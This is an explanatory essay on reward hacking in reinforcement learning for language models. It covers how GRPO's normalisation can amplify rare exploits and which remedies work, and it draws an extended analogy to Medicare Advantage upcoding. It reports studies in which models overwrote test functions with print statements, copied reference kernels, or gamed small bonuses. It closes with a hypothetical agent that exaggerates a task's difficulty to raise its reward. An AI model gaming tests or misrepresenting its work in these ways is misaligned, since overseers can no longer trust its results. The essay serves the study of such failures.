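Fu and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to GRPO's own normalisation, which limits how far an extreme score can pull the policy. The Llama run shows that this normalisation isn't a complete defence. Dividing by the group's spread also works against PAR, because the sigmoid shrinks the gaps between scores and the division widens them again.

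PAR helped most with algorithms that train a critic. With one of these, A2C, training on the plain score reduced Gemma2-9B's win rate from about 50% to zero within a few hundred steps, and PAR prevented the collapse. A reward between 0 and 1 is easier for a critic to predict than one that drifts upwards without limit. Part of PAR's benefit may therefore come from keeping the critic's estimates of expected reward from breaking down, which is different from discouraging exploits.

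### Discounting advantages that a small error would reverse

A more recent method keeps the reward unchanged and assesses how far each advantage can be trusted. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on errors in an advantage's sign, which can make training reinforce a bad answer.

A typical reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of them. Ono and colleagues calculate how much those weights would have to change before the answer's advantage changed sign:

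Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here A is the answer's advantage (its reward minus the group mean), h is the answer's features, and h̄ is the group's average features. The SignCert-PO algorithm multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against.

Suppose an exploit leads its group by 2 points but has unusual features, at a distance of 8 from the average. Its Δ is 0.25. An honest answer leads by 1 point at a distance of 2, so its Δ is 0.5. With ε at 0.3, the multipliers are −0.2 and 0.4, and the advantages become −0.4 and +0.4. Training now discourages the exploit even though the reward model scores it higher than the honest answer. Rescaling the rewards with a rising curve could not do this, because the exploit would still score higher.

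The comparison algorithm was a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. A stronger model provided the judgements in place of humans. Win rates are measured against reference answers supplied with the datasets.

| Task and model | Starting model | GRPO variant | SignCert-PO | Best of three other methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
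| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% | 78.3% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% | 48.6% |

On the instruction-following task, both models performed worse after training with the GRPO variant than before, so subtracting the group's mean did not prevent hacking there. SignCert-PO improved on the starting model in every reported comparison. Its largest gain was with the smallest model, whose reward model lost accuracy fastest during training. On a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate only from 87.3% to 89.0%.

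The difference between 21.0% and 60.0% also depends on when training ends. The GRPO variant reached about 56% partway through and then declined, so stopping at the right time would have recovered most of the difference, provided someone could have recognised when to stop. Two other judges ranked the methods they compared in the same order. Both algorithms collapsed when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was very weak.

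In a toy version of the problem, SignCert-PO worked as in the example above. It suppressed the two exploits, which had the largest advantages and the most unusual features. With language models, it instead gave the least weight mostly to answers close to the group mean, whose features were hardly more unusual than those of other answers. A simpler variant that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3% on the Pythia 1B task. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving little weight to answers near the group mean, which offers little protection against an exploit that the reward model scores far above the rest of its group.

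## How scoring within a group of answers can amplify rare exploits

GRPO's standard formula for scoring an answer against the rest of its group is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the group's mean score doesn't change the direction of the average update, but dividing by the standard deviation can. In some groups, the division turns a trivial difference between two bad answers into the strongest push the formula can give.

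### What the division does to eight answers

Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times and earns 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If one answer is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(1 × 7)/8 = 0.33, so the correct answer's advantage is 0.875/0.33 ≈ 2.65. If four answers are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.

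Now suppose that all eight answers are wrong, but one earns a stray bonus of 0.01, perhaps for tidy formatting. The mean is 0.00125, the standard deviation is 0.0033, and the advantage is again 2.65. Dividing every reward by 100 divides both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage by 100, so the size of the bonus cancels out.

| Group of eight | Advantage of each rewarded answer | Size of the group's update | Size without the division |
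| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One correct | 2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Four correct | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| None correct, one bonus of 0.01 | 2.65 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| None correct, no bonus | none rewarded | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns use a result from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one group equals the standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and the wrong answers. Without the division, the standard deviation in that formula becomes its square. (The bonus row applies the same algebra to a smaller reward.)

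Lambert warns that the division gives higher advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. This is true of individual answers, but a group with one success still moves the model less than an evenly split group. The distortion is fairly mild with right-or-wrong rewards, since the division triples the update from the first group in the table and doubles the update from the second. By contrast, the division multiplies the update from the stray bonus by about 300.

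An advantage of 2.65 is arguably too low for a lone success. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a correct answer's advantage, calculated from the true mean and standard deviation, would be √(0.95/0.05) = 4.36, which no answer in a group of eight can reach. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that correct answers to difficult prompts score too low on average, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias. A rare honest solution to a hard problem should be strongly reinforced, but the formula uses only the rewards, so it reinforces a lone answer that cheats just as strongly.

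### Exploits on problems the model cannot solve

If a model nearly always fails at a problem, the one answer that earns any reward may well be a cheat. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening during the training of a model to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. Each task came with a working reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the model had to write a kernel to replace it. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus the reference's running time divided by the kernel's, and an incorrect one earned nothing.

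In early runs, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program, or wrapped it in code for handling errors. A copy that runs as fast as the original scores 1.3. Baronio and colleagues sampled 16 answers per task in their single-attempt training, so a copy would have an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, if the other 15 answers failed.

They blame the normalisation for reinforcing such kernels disproportionately. This is plausible, but they report no run without the division, and plain subtraction would also have favoured the copy, because nothing else in the group earned a reward. They kept the formula and instead switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that could write correct kernels more often, and gave zero to any answer that used PyTorch's own operators. The stronger model needed that check too, because when a task called for merging several operations, it rewrote the easy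 ones and left the computationally heavy ones in PyTorch.

Models that have finished training also cheat more on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) made three puzzles harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and found that the rate of cheating rose with difficulty for most of the five models and the puzzles. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks but did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases on harder versions. The models weren't being trained in these tests, so the results don't show whether training amplifies exploits. But they suggest that exploits are most common where honest answers score lowest, which is also where GRPO would reinforce exploits most strongly.

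Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, followed this process while training two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

For about the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many of their answers but failed anyway, because the new tests still contained checks that their own code could not pass. Over the next 15 or so steps, they mostly went back to attempting the problems, with little success. Then they began rewriting the tests again, this time successfully, by replacing the checks with print statements that passed regardless of what the code did. This sequence occurred in both models with all five random seeds.

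Wu and Tang suspected that the return to cheating depended on how little reward the models were getting for honest work. When they substituted easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them and never went back to cheating, but Llama solved fewer and did go back. They also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner the cheating returned. These results are good evidence that scarce honest reward drives the exploit, but weaker evidence about the division, because every run included it.

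Their remedy does show that dividing by the group's standard deviation makes a lone exploit awkward to penalise, because a penalty either leaves its advantage unchanged or completely reverses it. If seven answers merely compile and score 0.5 each, and an eighth scores 3.5 by cheating, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65. Deducting 2 points leaves it with 1.5, still the highest score in the group, and its advantage is still 2.65. Deducting 3.5 points puts it below the rest, and its advantage becomes −2.65.

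Wu and Tang subtract twice each answer's standardised "shortcut" score, which measures how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity on sentences about taking shortcuts. A single outlier in a group of eight answers would lose 5.3 points, easily enough to turn a positive score negative.

### Small bonuses in groups where every answer fails

The stray bonus in the table has real counterparts, because developers often add small rewards for brevity, formatting or progress. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, tested a deduction for length:

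reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus up to 0.3 for length

The deduction reaches its maximum at 512 characters, so any correct answer earns at least 0.7 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. But in a group where every answer is wrong, the shortest one earns the highest reward.

Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, sampling five answers per prompt. Before training, the model answered about 71.5% of problems correctly. After 40 steps of plain GRPO, it averaged 8.0% over four runs, and its answers had shrunk to between 3 and 18 tokens.

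Yu calls the scores behind this collapse "phantom advantages." In a typical all-wrong group, rewards might range from −0.30 to −0.05. Dividing by their standard deviation of about 0.09 spreads the advantages from roughly −1.4 to +1.4, as wide as in a group with both right and wrong answers. Without the division, the advantages would span about ±0.12, compared with ±0.7 for the mixed group.

Filtering can remove these groups if it is based on correctness. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. The training software that Yu used also lets engineers filter on total reward, but this keeps nearly every all-wrong group, because the length deduction gives the answers different totals.

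| Correct after 40 steps | With the division | Without the division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| Discard groups with equal total rewards | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| Discard groups all right or all wrong | 75.4% | 73.8% |

The figures with the division are averages of four runs and the others come from single runs, so the small differences mean little. The large differences appeared again on harder problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, whose result fell to zero with the division and no filter, and reached 67.5% without the division.

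Shrinking the maximum deduction to 0.1 didn't prevent the collapse, as expected from the algebra. The kind of bonus did matter, as Yu saw no collapse in single runs that favoured the longest wrong answers or wrong answers in the correct format. A padded answer can still be right, but a one-token answer usually leaves out the working needed to get it right.

This collapse isn't strictly reward hacking, because the measured reward fell. The model's early answers were long enough to incur the full deduction, so by Yu's formula its average reward started at about 0.4. It ended below 0.1. Subtracting a baseline keeps the update pointing towards higher reward, but here the update had stopped doing so.

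Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a more extreme case with models that act over many steps. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step it also had to predict some features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and it earned a bonus of

0.1 × (accuracy of this prediction − accuracy of the previous one)

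Over an episode, the middle terms cancel as they do in Ng, Harada and Russell's potentials, so the bonuses can total at most 0.1, compared with a reward of 10. (Their theorem doesn't strictly apply, since the potential depends on the agent's own predictions.) But the software normalised the rewards of individual steps, pooling up to 200 steps from four attempts at the same task. When all four attempts failed, the steps differed mainly in the prediction bonus, and normalising stretched those differences into advantages as large as 5 to 9.

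The agents learned to make their surroundings predictable. By the end of training, they always predicted correctly but completed no tasks, and every episode ran to the 50-step limit. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise wouldn't just sit in a dark room.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Tasks completed, of 140 |
| --- | --- |
| Division, no bonus (mean of three runs) | 44.1% |
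| Division and bonus | 0.7% |
| Division and bonus, all-fail groups discarded | 40.7% |
| Bonus, no division | 52.9% |
| Neither | 57.9% |

The agents gave up a reward of 10 for bonuses that could total no more than 0.1, so here too the reward fell. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters collapsed in the same way, as did runs with a bonus one-tenth as large.

The same bonus caused no collapse under PPO, or under an algorithm that normalises across the whole batch of prompts. This suggests that the spread within a group caused the problem. The agent's ability to influence the bonus also mattered. When Wang replaced the bonus with random numbers of similar spread, performance dropped by about half but did not get stuck at zero. Removing the division after a collapse did not help, presumably because a model that never succeeds has no successes to learn from. Most of these variants had only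 one run, and all used models from one family, but a fall from 44% to under 1% is too large to be due to chance.

### How one inflated reward changes the other scores

An exploit also changes the advantages of the honest answers in its group. Suppose four of eight answers are good and earn a reward of 1, while the other four are poor and earn 0. The good answers have an advantage of +1 and the poor ones −1. Now suppose one of the poor answers instead exploits a flaw in the reward model and earns 10. The mean reward rises from 0.5 to 1.75 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 3.15.

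| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit | −1.00 | +2.62 |
| Each good answer | +1.00 | −0.24 |
| Each poor answer | −1.00 | −0.56 |

Training now discourages the good answers, and the gap between good and poor answers has shrunk from 2 to 0.32. If a monitor catches the exploit and sets its advantage to zero, the other seven answers still have negative advantages, because the mean and standard deviation were calculated with the exploit included.

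*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore reduces a suspicious answer's influence before calculating the group's statistics. It scores every answer in two ways and treats disagreement between the scores as a sign of unreliability. Each answer gets a weight between 0 and 1. The method uses these weights to estimate the group's centre and then to limit the size of each answer's advantage. If the whole group looks unreliable, the method shrinks all of the group's advantages.

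Using the weights at both stages makes the penalty on honest answers much smaller. In a group of seven honest answers with a reward of 0 and one exploit with a weight of 0.01, ordinary GRPO gives each honest answer an advantage of −0.38. Reducing the exploit's advantage afterwards doesn't change that. Weighting both the mean and the standard deviation brings it to −0.04. STAR-GRPO keeps the honest answers' advantages within about 0.0014 of zero and the exploit's within 0.01.

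The cleaner of its two experiments used medical questions. GPT-4o-mini graded a 4-billion-parameter model's answers against a list of criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the second score. A judge that played no part in training rated the resulting model 0.317, compared with 0.271 after ordinary GRPO. The share of criteria credited by the training grader but not by the judge fell from 24.6% to 22.0%, so most of the overcrediting remained.

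In the other test, the exploit was a mismatch between two models' vocabularies that let meaningless text score highly. STAR-GRPO avoided it, but its training also used a score calculated from properly decoded text, which alone would have removed much of the incentive. Tian and colleagues prove that an exploit that inflates both scores equally produces no disagreement to detect.

### Dropping the division

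The version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation is part of Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* for a different reason, to stop wrong answers from growing longer during training. GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. Liu and colleagues objected to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions.

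That extra weight can also help training, however. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved performance on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. If developers drop the division to avoid amplifying rare exploits, their models may also learn more slowly from rare honest successes.

Without division by the group's standard deviation, training still favors an exploit that receives full reward, as it does with any plain baseline. Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that omits this division. Reward hacking still occurred under Dr. GRPO, and their method reduced it.

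In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show where the remedy stops working. They trained models on maths problems with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for an answer of fewer than 200 tokens. After training on correctness alone, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 63.4% of test problems in at least one of four attempts. After training with both rewards, it solved 22.0% under GRPO and 21.2% under Dr. GRPO. In both cases, it had learned to write only a guess, about nine tokens long.

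Another of their experiments helps separate a fault in the reward from a fault in the division. Instead of brevity, they rewarded any negative final answer. This reward was deliberately flawed, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. They trained a smaller model with GRPO, and at every reward weight from 0.1 to 0.5, it ended up giving almost only negative answers, of which 2% to 3% were correct, compared with 31% correct after training on correctness alone.

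At equal weights, always answering with a negative number earns about 0.51, while the model trained on correctness would earn about 0.17. The collapsed model was therefore maximising its reward, and a change to the normalisation should not be expected to fix that. At a weight of 0.1, the same behaviour earns 0.12, compared with 0.28 for the model trained on correctness. GRPO still reached the worse policy, because when a group has no correct answers, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight.

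Dropping the division might have prevented the collapse at 0.1 on some problems, but not on those where the model finds the correct answer less than one time in nine, because a negative number still earns more on average there.

Li and colleagues instead give the side reward only when the answer is correct. A group with no correct answers then has no reward differences to amplify, with or without the division. On the brevity task, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 58.1% of the problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. The method depends on a correctness check that the model cannot fool. In Wu and Tang's experiment, an answer that rewrote the tests would have counted as correct and received the side reward too.

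## Inflating the inputs to the expectation: upcoding and its counterparts

Upcoding changes the data the expectation model uses to make its prediction. It is unusually easy to study in Medicare Advantage because traditional Medicare covers similar people but mostly pays doctors by procedure, regardless of diagnosis.

### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Doctors list diagnosis codes on the bills they send to an insurer. The insurer forwards the codes to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, and CMS groups them into condition categories. Each category has a coefficient, and a member's raw risk score is essentially a sum:

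raw score = coefficient for age and sex + coefficients for recorded conditions

CMS estimates the coefficients from traditional Medicare by calculating how much more people with each condition cost. It uses one year's diagnoses to set the next year's payment.

KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, whose plan receives $12,000 a year for an average member. Suppose the insurer searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, which has a coefficient of 0.186.

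| | Without the extra diagnosis | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Score after dividing by 1.067 and cutting 5.9% | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Payment for the year | $10,943 | $12,911 |

The division keeps the average score near 1 from year to year. The law requires the 5.9% cut to correct for private plans recording more diagnoses. The extra code raises the payment by $1,968, or 18%, whether or not anyone treats the obesity.

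Insurers find such codes through health risk assessments, done by questionnaire or home visit, and through chart reviews, in which staff or software search medical records for conditions that the doctor never put on a bill. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses supported only by these two methods brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023, or 8% of all payments to the plans. Some insurers also pay doctors for each code they confirm, or buy their practices. Meyers and colleagues (2025), cited by MedPAC, followed patients whose doctors joined corporate practices of this kind. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years, but they used no more care, and scores based on their prescriptions did not rise.

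### Telling sicker members from fuller records

High scores among an insurer's members could simply mean that sicker people join. Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, separated the two explanations by studying whole counties. If people move from traditional Medicare to a private plan and keep the same risk scores, the county's average score doesn't change, however sick or healthy the people who moved. If private plans record more, the average rises with every person who moves:

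average score = r + ρ · θ

Here θ is the share of the county's Medicare population in private plans, r is the average score if everyone had traditional Medicare, and ρ is the amount a private plan adds to a person's score. The slope of the average score against θ is therefore ρ.

Between 2006 and 2011, private enrolment grew quickly and unevenly across 3,128 counties, largely because of a new drug benefit. Geruso and Layton found that when the private share grew by 10 percentage points, the average score rose by 0.64% of the national average. Enrolling in a private plan therefore raised a person's score by about 6.4%, the same increase that would result if 39% of people in the market developed diabetes.

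The timing also suggests that the effect comes from how diagnoses are recorded. One year's diagnoses set the next year's score, so the effect should appear a year after people move. It did, with almost no effect in the same year. Growth in private enrolment wasn't associated with changes in death rates, or with changes in cancer rates in the counties where an independent registry collects them.

The estimate rose to 8.7% by the second year. It was about 16% for plans owned by doctors or hospitals, compared with 6% for other plans. Geruso and Layton suggest that it is easier to get doctors to record more when they share in the proceeds, although they can't rule out other differences between the plans.

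They checked the result on about 45,000 people in Massachusetts who were joining Medicare at 65. Before that age, scores moved in parallel for people who would later choose private plans and those who would choose traditional Medicare. Afterwards, the private group's scores rose by 4.7% to 5.8% more than the traditional group's, and the gap was about 10% after three years. The traditional group included only people with supplementary insurance, so the finding is more useful as a check on the county estimate than as a national figure.

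The legal correction recovers some of the money but does little to discourage the behaviour. Geruso and Layton show that subtracting a fixed amount from the payment leaves the incentive to record codes unchanged, much as a constant baseline leaves the incentive to use an exploit unchanged. The actual cut is a percentage, so it slightly reduces the reward for each code. If an insurer can pay a contractor $1 to find codes worth $1.50, the cut lowers their value to $1.41, and the search is still profitable.

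The cut also takes the same share from insurers that record no more than traditional Medicare. MedPAC estimates that in 2024 the cut cost insurers covering 16% of members more than they gained from extra recording. Eight organisations had average scores more than 20% above the traditional Medicare level.

### True diagnoses can also cause overpayment

Geruso and Layton define upcoding as any coding beyond what traditional Medicare would have recorded. This includes fraud, but also correct diagnoses that a patient may be glad to have. A correct diagnosis can still lead to overpayment, because CMS calculates the coefficients from people whose records are incomplete.

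Suppose 20 of 100 people have a certain condition. Those 20 cost $13,000 each and the other 80 cost $8,000 each, so the total is $900,000. In traditional Medicare, doctors record the condition for only half of the 20. The formula is fitted to these records, so it predicts an average cost of $13,000 for people with the code and $8,556 for people without it, a group that includes the ten undiagnosed patients.

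A private insurer enrols an identical group and correctly records all 20 cases. Its payment is

20 × $13,000 + 80 × $8,556 ≈ $944,400

This is 4.9% more than the group costs, even though every code is accurate. If the insurer also falsely gave the code to five healthy people, it would receive another $22,200.

MedPAC cites Oseran and colleagues (2025), who used laboratory results and medical records and found obesity and chronic kidney disease no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare. Kronick and colleagues (2025) found that private plans reported obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Together, these findings suggest that the difference lies in the recording. But even with data on real illness, it is hard to tell whether private plans are reporting people who aren't ill or traditional Medicare is missing many who are.

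### What the V28 model changed

CMS tried to make its risk model harder to inflate by introducing a 28th version, V28, which it phased in by thirds from 2024 to 2026. V28 drops some diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often and limits how much others can add. For example, it drops angina, a type of chest pain, which the heaviest-coding fifth of contracts had reported 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. Plans were paid more under the old model for diabetes patients with complications, and private plans reported those complications far more often than traditional Medicare did. V28 gives all three diabetes categories the same coefficient, so recording a more severe diabetes code no longer raises the payment.

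In 2024, the old model alone would have put private plan enrollees' scores about 18% above those of comparable people in traditional Medicare, and V28 alone would have put them about 9% above. Because V28 counted for only a third of that year's payments, the actual gap was about 14%. MedPAC (2026) estimated in a conference presentation that 2024 payments would have been $10 billion higher under the old model alone.

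V28 generally had the largest effect on the organisations that had recorded most. Scores fell by 8.5 points on average among those that had been 15% to 20% above the traditional level, and by 23.3 points among those more than 25% above it. But V28 was imprecise, and three organisations with almost identical gaps of just under 15% under the old model ended up with gaps of 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8%.

For 2026, the first year in which V28 applies in full, MedPAC projects a gap of about 10%. The 5.9% cut removes part of it:

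1.103 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04

The remaining 4% is worth $22 billion. (Most of the rest of the excess cost of Medicare Advantage comes from favourable selection, the tendency of people who cost less than their scores predict to join.)

This projection could be too low. MedPAC based it on the trend under the old model and made no explicit allowance for insurers learning which codes still raise payments under the new one. Insurers have adapted before. According to Correa and Patil's *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, the gap left after the legal cut grew from about 4% in 2018 and 2019 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, and companies already sell software and training for V28.

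Removing a diagnosis from the formula can also give plans a reason to avoid people who really have it, because they may be more expensive to treat and the plan gets nothing extra for the condition. Fair payment therefore depends on information that insurers have an interest in distorting.

### The dispute over what remains

Some CMS staff arrive at a much smaller figure. They calculated that if V28 had been in force in 2022, the gap left after the cut required by law would have been between 1.5% and 2.0%.

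The estimates are closer than they look because the CMS figure is for 2022 and MedPAC's is for 2026. If the gap grows by 0.7 percentage points a year, as MedPAC now assumes, the CMS estimate would be 4.3% to 4.8% by 2026. KFF also considers the two estimates consistent after accounting for growth. Arnold Ventures (2026), a funder that campaigns for lower payments, notes that CMS reproduced MedPAC's 2022 result when it used the same method, and that both put V28's effect at around 8%.

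CMS's official position has been more favourable to insurers. The law allows it to make a cut larger than the 5.9% minimum, but it has never done so. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare*, from the insurers' trade association AHIP, quotes the agency's conclusion that the minimum cut "is sufficient to reflect differences in coding patterns". That conclusion was a judgement about whether to adjust payments further, and it is weak evidence against a measurement that CMS staff can reproduce.

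The Better Medicare Alliance (2026), an industry group, objects that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of total overpayments for 2024. MedPAC's chair defended the estimates at the group's own forum in September (Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*). The objection is a fair reason to distrust the exact numbers. In one year, MedPAC lowered its estimate of the coding gap for 2025 from about 16% to 12%, partly because it had overestimated how fast recording would grow. But other evidence also points to a gap, including Geruso and Layton's county method, which doesn't depend on MedPAC's assumptions.

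### What audits can catch

Medicare requires evidence in the medical record for every diagnosis that affects payment. Auditors check a sample of members and ask for money back when the evidence is missing, so the audits target false or unsupported diagnoses. An audit that caught every unsupported code would not recover any of the $944,400 in the example above, because all 20 diagnoses were true.

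For many years the audits recovered very little. Audits of 2007 payments recovered $13.7 million from 37 contracts. In 2025 CMS announced that it would audit every eligible contract each year, and it selected 355 contracts for audits of 2019 payments.

Unsupported codes can be expensive. In September 2026, federal inspectors reported that one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan had been overpaid by almost $180 million over two years (Parduhn, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, 2026). A month earlier, a home health company agreed to pay $2.4 million over allegations that it had inflated codes for members of Cigna and Humana plans (Mukherjee, *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*, 2026). In November, CMS proposed new audit rules that it expects to recover about $9 billion for each payment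 year (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026).

Subtracting that $9 billion from MedPAC's $22 billion would be wrong, because nobody knows how much the two sums overlap. Traditional Medicare's records also contain unsupported codes, and where these are as common as in Medicare Advantage's records, they don't contribute to MedPAC's gap.

Errors in traditional Medicare's records can also make payments unfair to insurers. If some patients there are coded for a condition they don't have, the average cost of people with that code comes out too low, and so does the coefficient. An insurer that had to support all its own codes would then receive too little for its genuine cases. CMS once planned to adjust for this in its audits but later issued a rule that dropped the adjustment. Humana sued, and in September 2025 a court struck down the rule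 because CMS had not explained the change properly. CMS has appealed.

### Hospitals and surgeons

Hospitals also supply the inputs to their own expected results. Under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, Medicare cuts payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than predicted. Risk-adjusted readmissions fell after Congress created the programme. *Association of Coded Severity With Readmission Reduction After the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Ibrahim et al., 2018) attributed nearly two-thirds of the fall in the targeted conditions to an increase in the severity that hospitals recorded.

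Much of that increase may have had nothing to do with the penalty. Ody and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, note that a new standard for electronic claims let hospitals list more diagnoses per patient at about the same time. Allowing for this change reduced the apparent improvement in readmissions by 48%. Hospitals may simply have filled in the extra fields, so a change in a form can look like an improvement in care even if nobody is trying to game the score.

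New York's report cards for heart surgery are an older case. From around 1990, the state published death rates after bypass operations, adjusted for risk factors that the hospitals themselves reported. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the reported rate of chronic lung disease more than doubled within a few years. They calculated that fuller reporting of risk factors could explain 41% of the fall in risk-adjusted deaths. The rest of the fall may have been real improvement.

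### Length as an input to a language model's expected score

The nearest equivalent in RLHF is a reward corrected for answer length, since reward models learn from human raters to overrate long answers. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the average reward of answers of similar length and subtract it. Because this baseline depends on the answer, it doesn't cancel out as an ordinary baseline does, and subtracting it can stop padding from raising the reward. But it also means that the model being trained can change its own baseline by changing the length of its answer.

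Suppose that a reward model and its length correction give these scores:

| Answer | Reward | Average reward at that length | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good answer, 200 words | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| The same answer padded to 400 words | 6.5 | 6 | +0.5 |
| Curt answer, 20 words | 2.5 | 1 | +1.5 |

The correction removes the reward for padding, but the curt answer now scores best because most 20-word answers are even worse. By answering so briefly, the model puts itself in a category with a low expected score, much as an upcoding insurer puts a member in a category with high expected costs. But the model can't misreport its length, because software counts the words. It has to actually write a short answer, and users will notice if the answer is too short.

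In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) build the correction into the reward model. They split the reward into a length part and a quality part, and train the sum of the two to predict human preferences. Additional training terms push the length part to correlate with the answer's length and the quality part to be uncorrelated with it. They then discard the length part and train the language model on the quality part.

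In their test, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. They then trained Vicuna-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with each kind of reward. GPT-4 judged the models trained with ODIN better at similar lengths, except for very short answers. Eight students in a small study also judged the ODIN models better.

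Their results also suggest that some of the bias remained. When people preferred the shorter of two answers, the corrected reward model agreed with them only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% before the correction. When they preferred the longer one, it agreed 82.4% of the time. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so these figures imply that the corrected model scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, down from 78%. This is probably because the training removed the correlation across a mixed batch of prompts, and the correlation may remain between two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that policy training depends on.

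Benchmarks use similar corrections. AlpacaEval asks a judge model to compare a system's answers with those of a reference model. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a statistical model to the judge's verdicts and use it to predict how often the system would win if both answers were equally long. They limited the size of the correction to discourage anyone from exploiting it by cutting answers short.

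Later that year, Zheng and colleagues, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a system that gave the same answer to every prompt. The answer imitated the layout of the judge's instructions and confused the judge, a 2023 version of GPT-4. The main exploit was an attack on the outcome, the judge's verdict. The length correction did not stop it and raised the system's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%, presumably because the fixed answer was shorter than most of the reference answers.

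### When a model describes its own task

A model's own account of how hard its task is would be a closer parallel to a diagnosis. For example, a coding agent might describe a bug and then try to fix it. A separate expectation model would estimate the chance of success from that description, and the agent's reward would be the result minus the estimate.

If the agent describes the bug plainly, the estimate is 0.6, and a successful fix earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If it describes the bug as obscure and badly documented, the estimate falls to 0.3, and the same fix earns 0.7. Training would favour the more pessimistic description even if every statement in it were true, just as an insurer profits from a thorough but honest search for diagnoses. The claim that a real agent would learn to do this is an inference from the arithmetic and from insurers' behaviour, not an experimental finding.

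PPO would not reward the exaggeration in this way, even though its critic's forecast also depends on what the model has written so far. If a gloomy description lowers the forecast from 0.6 to 0.3, the advantage for writing it is −0.3. The successful fix then has an advantage of 0.7, for a total of 0.4, the same as with a plain description. Medicare makes no such deduction when an insurer adds a code, so the insurer keeps the whole gain.

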